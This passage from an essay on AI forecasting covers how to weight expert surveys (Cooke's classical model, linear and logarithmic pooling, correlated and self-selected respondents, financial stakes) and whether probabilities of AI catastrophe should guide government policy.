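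The forecaster could instead publish both figures, 30% without action and 10% with it. This is more useful to a government, but only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can score the other figure. Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. Alexander explains that an already bad economy may help a party win an election, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that the party caused it. Similarly, governments may be more likely to act when AI systems already look dangerous. Disasters could then be more common in futures where governments act, even if acting reduces the risk.

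The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study causal forecasts, since researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Around November 2025, the institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even if the AI forecasters improve, someone will still have to show that skill at predicting a game carries over to governments, whose decisions nobody can replay.

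### Matters of degree, and questions that move

One objection to the table is that all its distinctions are matters of degree. No sharp line separates 60 resolved cases from 80, and forecasters may know only roughly how to recombine the parts of a question. The boundary between "possible" and "shown" is especially arbitrary, because evidence of skill builds up one result at a time. A question's place in the table also depends on its wording. Whether a given bill will pass this year and how governments will regulate AI in 2040 are both questions about AI legislation, but the second belongs near the bottom.

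The objection is correct, but readers can still use the classes to see what kind of evidence is missing. More scored forecasts could show that someone is an expert on AI revenue, but scoring time-horizon forecasts would not establish how long a horizon amounts to human-level AI, however many were scored.

Questions can also move between classes. Forecasters had much less usable data on takeoff speed before companies began publishing measurements of automated research in 2026. The timing of mathematical discoveries may also be starting to move. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Forecasters could now predict how many problems on a fixed list AI will solve in a year, and learn from the results, even if they still can't say when it will solve a particular one.

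Other questions may become harder. Benchmarks saturate, and METR has been running out of tasks that the best models fail. Politics could disrupt even the steadiest trends. Nardo asks whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. If they do, next year's computing power will depend on a geopolitical crisis, and someone who learned to forecast it from hardware trends may no longer have the relevant expertise.

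The best forecaster for the same kind of question can change over time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems on general short-range questions by an average of only 0.26 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance and was far smaller than in 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places in summer 2026, but only six of the top ten.

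## How to weight expert surveys by type of question

A survey of AI forecasts often gives separate figures for AI specialists, superforecasters and the public, and a reader who wants one answer has to combine them. The simplest way is to weight everyone equally, which lets individual errors cancel but gives careless answers as much weight as careful ones. A reader can also give more weight to people with better credentials or better forecasting records.

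Credentials are a poor guide to who will judge well. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings were poor predictors of actual performance. In Pursuit's *Harnessing the power of experts*, Burgman describes a later project with the US intelligence service in which five groups worked independently. All five found that only earlier performance on similar questions predicted who would judge unknown facts well, while experience, publications and status did not.

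### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by their record is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the procedure:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. Cooke recommended eight to ten questions, and Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15.
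2. For every test question and every question of real interest, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the low figure, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the high one.
3. The analyst calculates a calibration score. The three figures create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the actual shares over *M* questions are *s*₁ to *s*₄ and the expected shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the analyst computes 2*M* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
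4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and scales the remaining products to add up to 100%. The final forecast is the average of the experts' probability distributions with these weights.

Suppose three experts answer ten questions about percentages. Each expert's middle figure is always 50, the true values that fall within each expert's range are split evenly above and below 50, and the cut-off is 0.05.

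| | True values below, inside and above the range | Calibration | Range | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 8, 1 | 0.83 | 30–70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 80% |
| Ben | 2, 6, 2 | 0.10 | 40–60 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Cleo | 3, 4, 3 | 0.002 | 45–55 | 1.76 | 0.004 | 0% |

Cleo gives the most precise answers but gets no weight, because the true value fell outside her range six times out of ten. Ben's ranges missed four times, but ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck. If all four of Ben's misses had been on the high side, as they might be for someone who underestimates AI progress, his calibration score would have been 0.008 and he would have received no weight either.

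Real experts often resemble Cleo. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in earlier studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Only 6.7% of combined forecasts, some weighted equally and some by performance, scored that low.

The answers to the questions of interest seldom become known, so researchers evaluate the method on the test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of them. On the new questions, performance-weighted forecasts were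 slightly less well calibrated than equal-weighted ones but considerably more precise. When Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, members differed far less in performance than in the real panels, so luck doesn't explain why some experts did better.

Cooke co-wrote both evaluations of his own method, and earlier results were mixed. Colson and Cooke describe one analysis in which performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could be chance, and a later one of 40 studies that found no significant difference. Both analyses removed one test question at a time and predicted it from the others. Colson and Cooke object that removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and those weights are then used to predict it. The objection is sound, but their tests show only that skill carries over between test questions in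 the same study.

Much of the benefit of weighting experts is available without scoring anyone. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the best weighted method. Combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median gave errors only about 1.13 times as large. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, and the true number was 200. People who run AI surveys can get most of this improvement by asking for ranges and combining them with equal weights.

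### Test questions for AI

According to Hanea and Nane, the ideal test question is a prediction on the same subject and in the same format as the question of interest. They see no reason to believe that experts who perform well on one type of task will perform well on another, and write that researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects.

A test on present facts about AI, such as how many chips a company bought last year, would mostly reward people who follow the news. Predicting next year's benchmark scores is a good test for someone who will forecast the scores of the year after. It tests only part of what someone needs to forecast the date of human-level AI, because that also requires judging what level of ability would be enough.

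The outcomes of benchmark questions also tend to share causes, but the calibration score is calculated as if every question were independent. An expert who expected fast progress may therefore get nearly all the weight in a fast year and lose it to someone else in a slow one.

LEAP's experts already give three percentiles for many quantities, so its organisers could calculate such weights for short-range questions. For questions about catastrophe, weighting would probably change little, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to people's estimates of the risk. The classical model is also rarely used for yes-or-no events, which need many more test questions.

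### Combining 9% and 1%

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two common ways to combine such forecasts. *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities, which gives 5% here. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the log-odds, here −2.31 and −4.60, which gives −3.45, or a probability of 3.1%.

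| Weight on experts | Weight on superforecasters | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

The method of combining forecasts can matter almost as much as the weights. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities (linear pooling) when one expert is right and the reader can't tell which. It also notes that averaging log odds (logarithmic pooling) for single events can give inconsistent answers. For example, if three experts each give 50% to a different one of three possible outcomes and 25% to the others, logarithmic pooling gives each outcome 32.5%, so the total is less than 100% even though one of them must happen. A commenter replied that on single yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, logarithmic pooling and the median have both been more accurate than averaging probabilities.

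A reader who first thought the two groups equally likely to be right would need evidence favouring the experts by four to one to justify weights of 80 to 20. The tournament's four AI results favoured the experts by two to four to one if they reflected a single surprise, so 80% is at the upper end of what that evidence supports. But those results were mostly about benchmarks, and this question is about one philosopher's verdict. If there is an even chance that success on benchmarks is irrelevant to that verdict, the experts' weight falls to 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. These weights are the chances that each group is right, so they fit the linear pool, which gives about 6% when the experts' weight is 65%.

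Equal weights would be reasonable for someone who thinks the experts did better only because they heard about new results sooner or are optimistic about technology in general. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters on human-level AI. Establishing one would require both groups to forecast several separate advances over several years and to answer questions about what a benchmark result means for real work.

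A weighted average of the two groups' answers can't exceed 9%, even though both groups underestimated all four AI results. Both also answered before ChatGPT's release. A reader in December 2026 will learn much more from what AI has done since then than from reweighting the 2022 answers.

### Specialists or superforecasters

Some people who work on AI safety think superforecasters' views on AI should be given almost no weight. They argue that a forecasting record is a reason to trust someone only in the field where they built it, and that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI benchmarks. They add that the superforecasters they have met often know little about AI and rely on general rules, such as that new technologies rarely cause disasters. Some of the top forecasters in the AI Digest survey were specialists in AI risk.

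A good record of forecasting benchmarks doesn't establish skill at forecasting takeoff or catastrophe. Those questions also involve politics, economics and the behaviour of institutions, and nobody has a tested record on all of them. Even on short-range questions, specialists as a group have not done consistently better than other forecasters. For example, LEAP's experts and superforecasters made almost the same forecast of the longest time horizon for 2026. A few specialists have done very well, and their forecasts are worth reading, but their success doesn't justify giving more weight to specialists in general.

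Views attributed to "superforecasters" can also depend on who recruited the forecasters. Sempere notes that Samotsvety, his own forecasting group, expected more change from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

It makes sense to give specialists moderately more weight on questions about next year's benchmarks. Superforecasters have the more relevant record for predicting a vote in Congress. Neither group has earned extra weight on questions about catastrophe.

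### Experts who read the same things

Agreement among experts is more convincing if they reached it separately. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% and end at 25%. Each has found evidence of three to one against the event. If their evidence is independent, together it is nine to one against, and a reader should put the probability at 10%. If both have read the same report, the right answer is still 25%. The answer also depends on where the experts started. If both had started at 10% and independent evidence had raised each of them to 25%, the combined probability would be 50%.

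Analysts sometimes *extremize* an average forecast, pushing it away from 50% to account for evidence that only some of the forecasters have. According to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no adjustment, because the members already share so much information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the more information experts share, the less an analyst should extremize, and that sometimes the average should move towards 50%.

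Many AI forecasters look at the same METR graph, read the same scenarios and know one another. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead to correlated errors. If the errors of LEAP's 339 experts had a correlation of 0.3, the panel would provide only as much information as about 3.3 independent experts (339 / (1 + 338 × 0.3)). Adding a thousand similar people would hardly change that, but adding people who use other methods and sources might.

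### Who answers, and what they gain

A survey's weight should also depend on how its respondents came to be in it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar bias among forecasters, whose community overlaps with groups worried about existential risk.

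A modest difference in response rates between groups can noticeably change a survey's result. If 30% of a profession is seriously worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to answer a survey, they will make up 46% of respondents (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7)).

Selection can also hide the views of sceptics who have left the field or never joined it. A large majority among AI specialists is therefore weaker evidence than the same majority would be among people chosen for unrelated reasons. But selection doesn't prove that the respondents are wrong. Doctors, for example, worry more about infections than most people do, partly because they know more about them.

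A financial stake can make a forecaster more or less reliable. An investor who loses money when a forecast fails has a reason to be accurate, while a founder raising money gains when others believe an optimistic forecast, whether or not it comes true. Suppose an employee with shares in an AI company would predict fast progress 90% of the time when it is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't, while someone with nothing to gain would do so 80% and 20% of the time. The employee's prediction is weaker evidence of fast progress, because it is only 1.5 times as likely when fast progress is coming as when it isn't, compared with four times for the other person's.

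Other groups have interests too. Safety organisations may attract donations by warning of danger, and consultants can earn fees by reassuring clients. A statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when company employees ask governments to help slow the work they are paid to do.

Money can also affect the measurements that settle forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict. Until then, surveys should at least publish separate results for people with and without a financial stake.

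### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use probabilities of AI catastrophe at all. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record. Insurers can use data on thousands of past car accidents, and astronomers can combine physics with observations of small asteroids to estimate the danger from large ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no such theory.

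Narayanan and Kapoor also think a track record can't help, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes errors about rare events. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never reports anything below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably which is better. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and by a rough calculation about 80,000 would be enough, or around 800 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Skill with rare events can therefore be tested in principle, but nobody has 800 resolved questions about AI catastrophes.

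Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. On catastrophe, they want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also work if the risk is high.

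Governments can't avoid the problem by refusing to name a number, because their decisions imply one. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 units. It is worth paying for if

probability of disaster × 0.5 × 1,000 > cost of the precaution

If the precaution costs one unit, the threshold is 0.2%. A government that rejects it on these grounds is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if no official has said so.

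The threshold also shows when the weighting of experts matters. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. If these figures applied to the disaster in the example, both groups would support a precaution costing one unit and reject one costing 50 units, which is justified only if the risk exceeds 10%. For a precaution costing five units, the decision would depend on which group the government trusts, because the 1% threshold lies between the two estimates.

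This arithmetic doesn't make either figure reliable. It also stops being useful if someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, since any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager. They are also still right to demand that governments explain costly policies to the public, and a median expert estimate of 3% is a weak explanation.

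In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends using probabilities in policy, even for long-range and unique events. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. This accountability works for forecasts of progress but is much weaker for forecasts of catastrophe, which may never be scored.

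### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues suggest a way to use forecasts without settling on a probability. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could prepare for early human-level AI in the same way. They would choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and decide in advance which events would make them change their plans.

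This is a sensible use of forecasts that nobody can score, and it keeps planners from relying on one date. But there are always more plausible scenarios than money to prepare for them. Deciding whether to assign a hundred officials or five to early human-level AI requires at least a rough idea of how likely it is. Sempere adds that scenario planning could be worse than forecasting, since it may depend even more on planners knowing how events could unfold, and may give them no way to notice that none of their scenarios fits.

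Scenarios and rough probabilities work better together. Planners can use scenarios to decide what to prepare for and probabilities to decide how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say how their answers would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% estimate alone whether a particular action would help.

### Reading a survey item

How much of a survey answer to use depends on what kind of expertise the question permits:

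| Class of question | What to use |
|---|---|
| Expertise shown | The forecaster or tool with the record |
| Possible but not yet shown | A trend with wide margins if there is a long series of measurements, otherwise the median |
| On parts only | Forecasts of the parts, and respondents' reasons for how they combined them |
| No present basis | The reasons and the spread |

If a person or model has shown expertise on a type of question, a survey of everyone else adds little. For example, the trained language model has shown expertise in predicting which of two research methods will perform better.

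For next year's time horizon, the trend is a better starting point than the survey median, because the median forecast in the 2022 tournament did not beat simple extrapolation. The best models could complete tasks of about 40 hours in November 2026. Doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months give roughly 130 and 400 hours a year later. A survey median outside that range is worth investigating, since the respondents may know of something that will change the trend, or may just be cautious. The median is the natural choice for a bill in Congress, which has no trend to extend, and is also useful for a new benchmark with only one or two published scores.

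For the date of human-level AI, LEAP's median of 2050 is less useful than the assumptions behind it. A reader can check what respondents thought AI could not yet do, and whether AI has done it since. If someone gave a late date because AI could not make original discoveries in mathematics, the events of 2026 are a reason to discount that date, whatever the person's credentials. They are a much weaker reason to discount a late date based on expected delays from robotics or regulation.

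Averaging experts' forecasts of catastrophe hides the most useful information, which is how widely the forecasts differ. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from 0.25% to 12%, so the median of 3% describes few of them well. A government can check whether a policy is worthwhile at both ends of that range. If it is, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If the answer changes within the range, officials have to judge the arguments themselves and say openly that they did.
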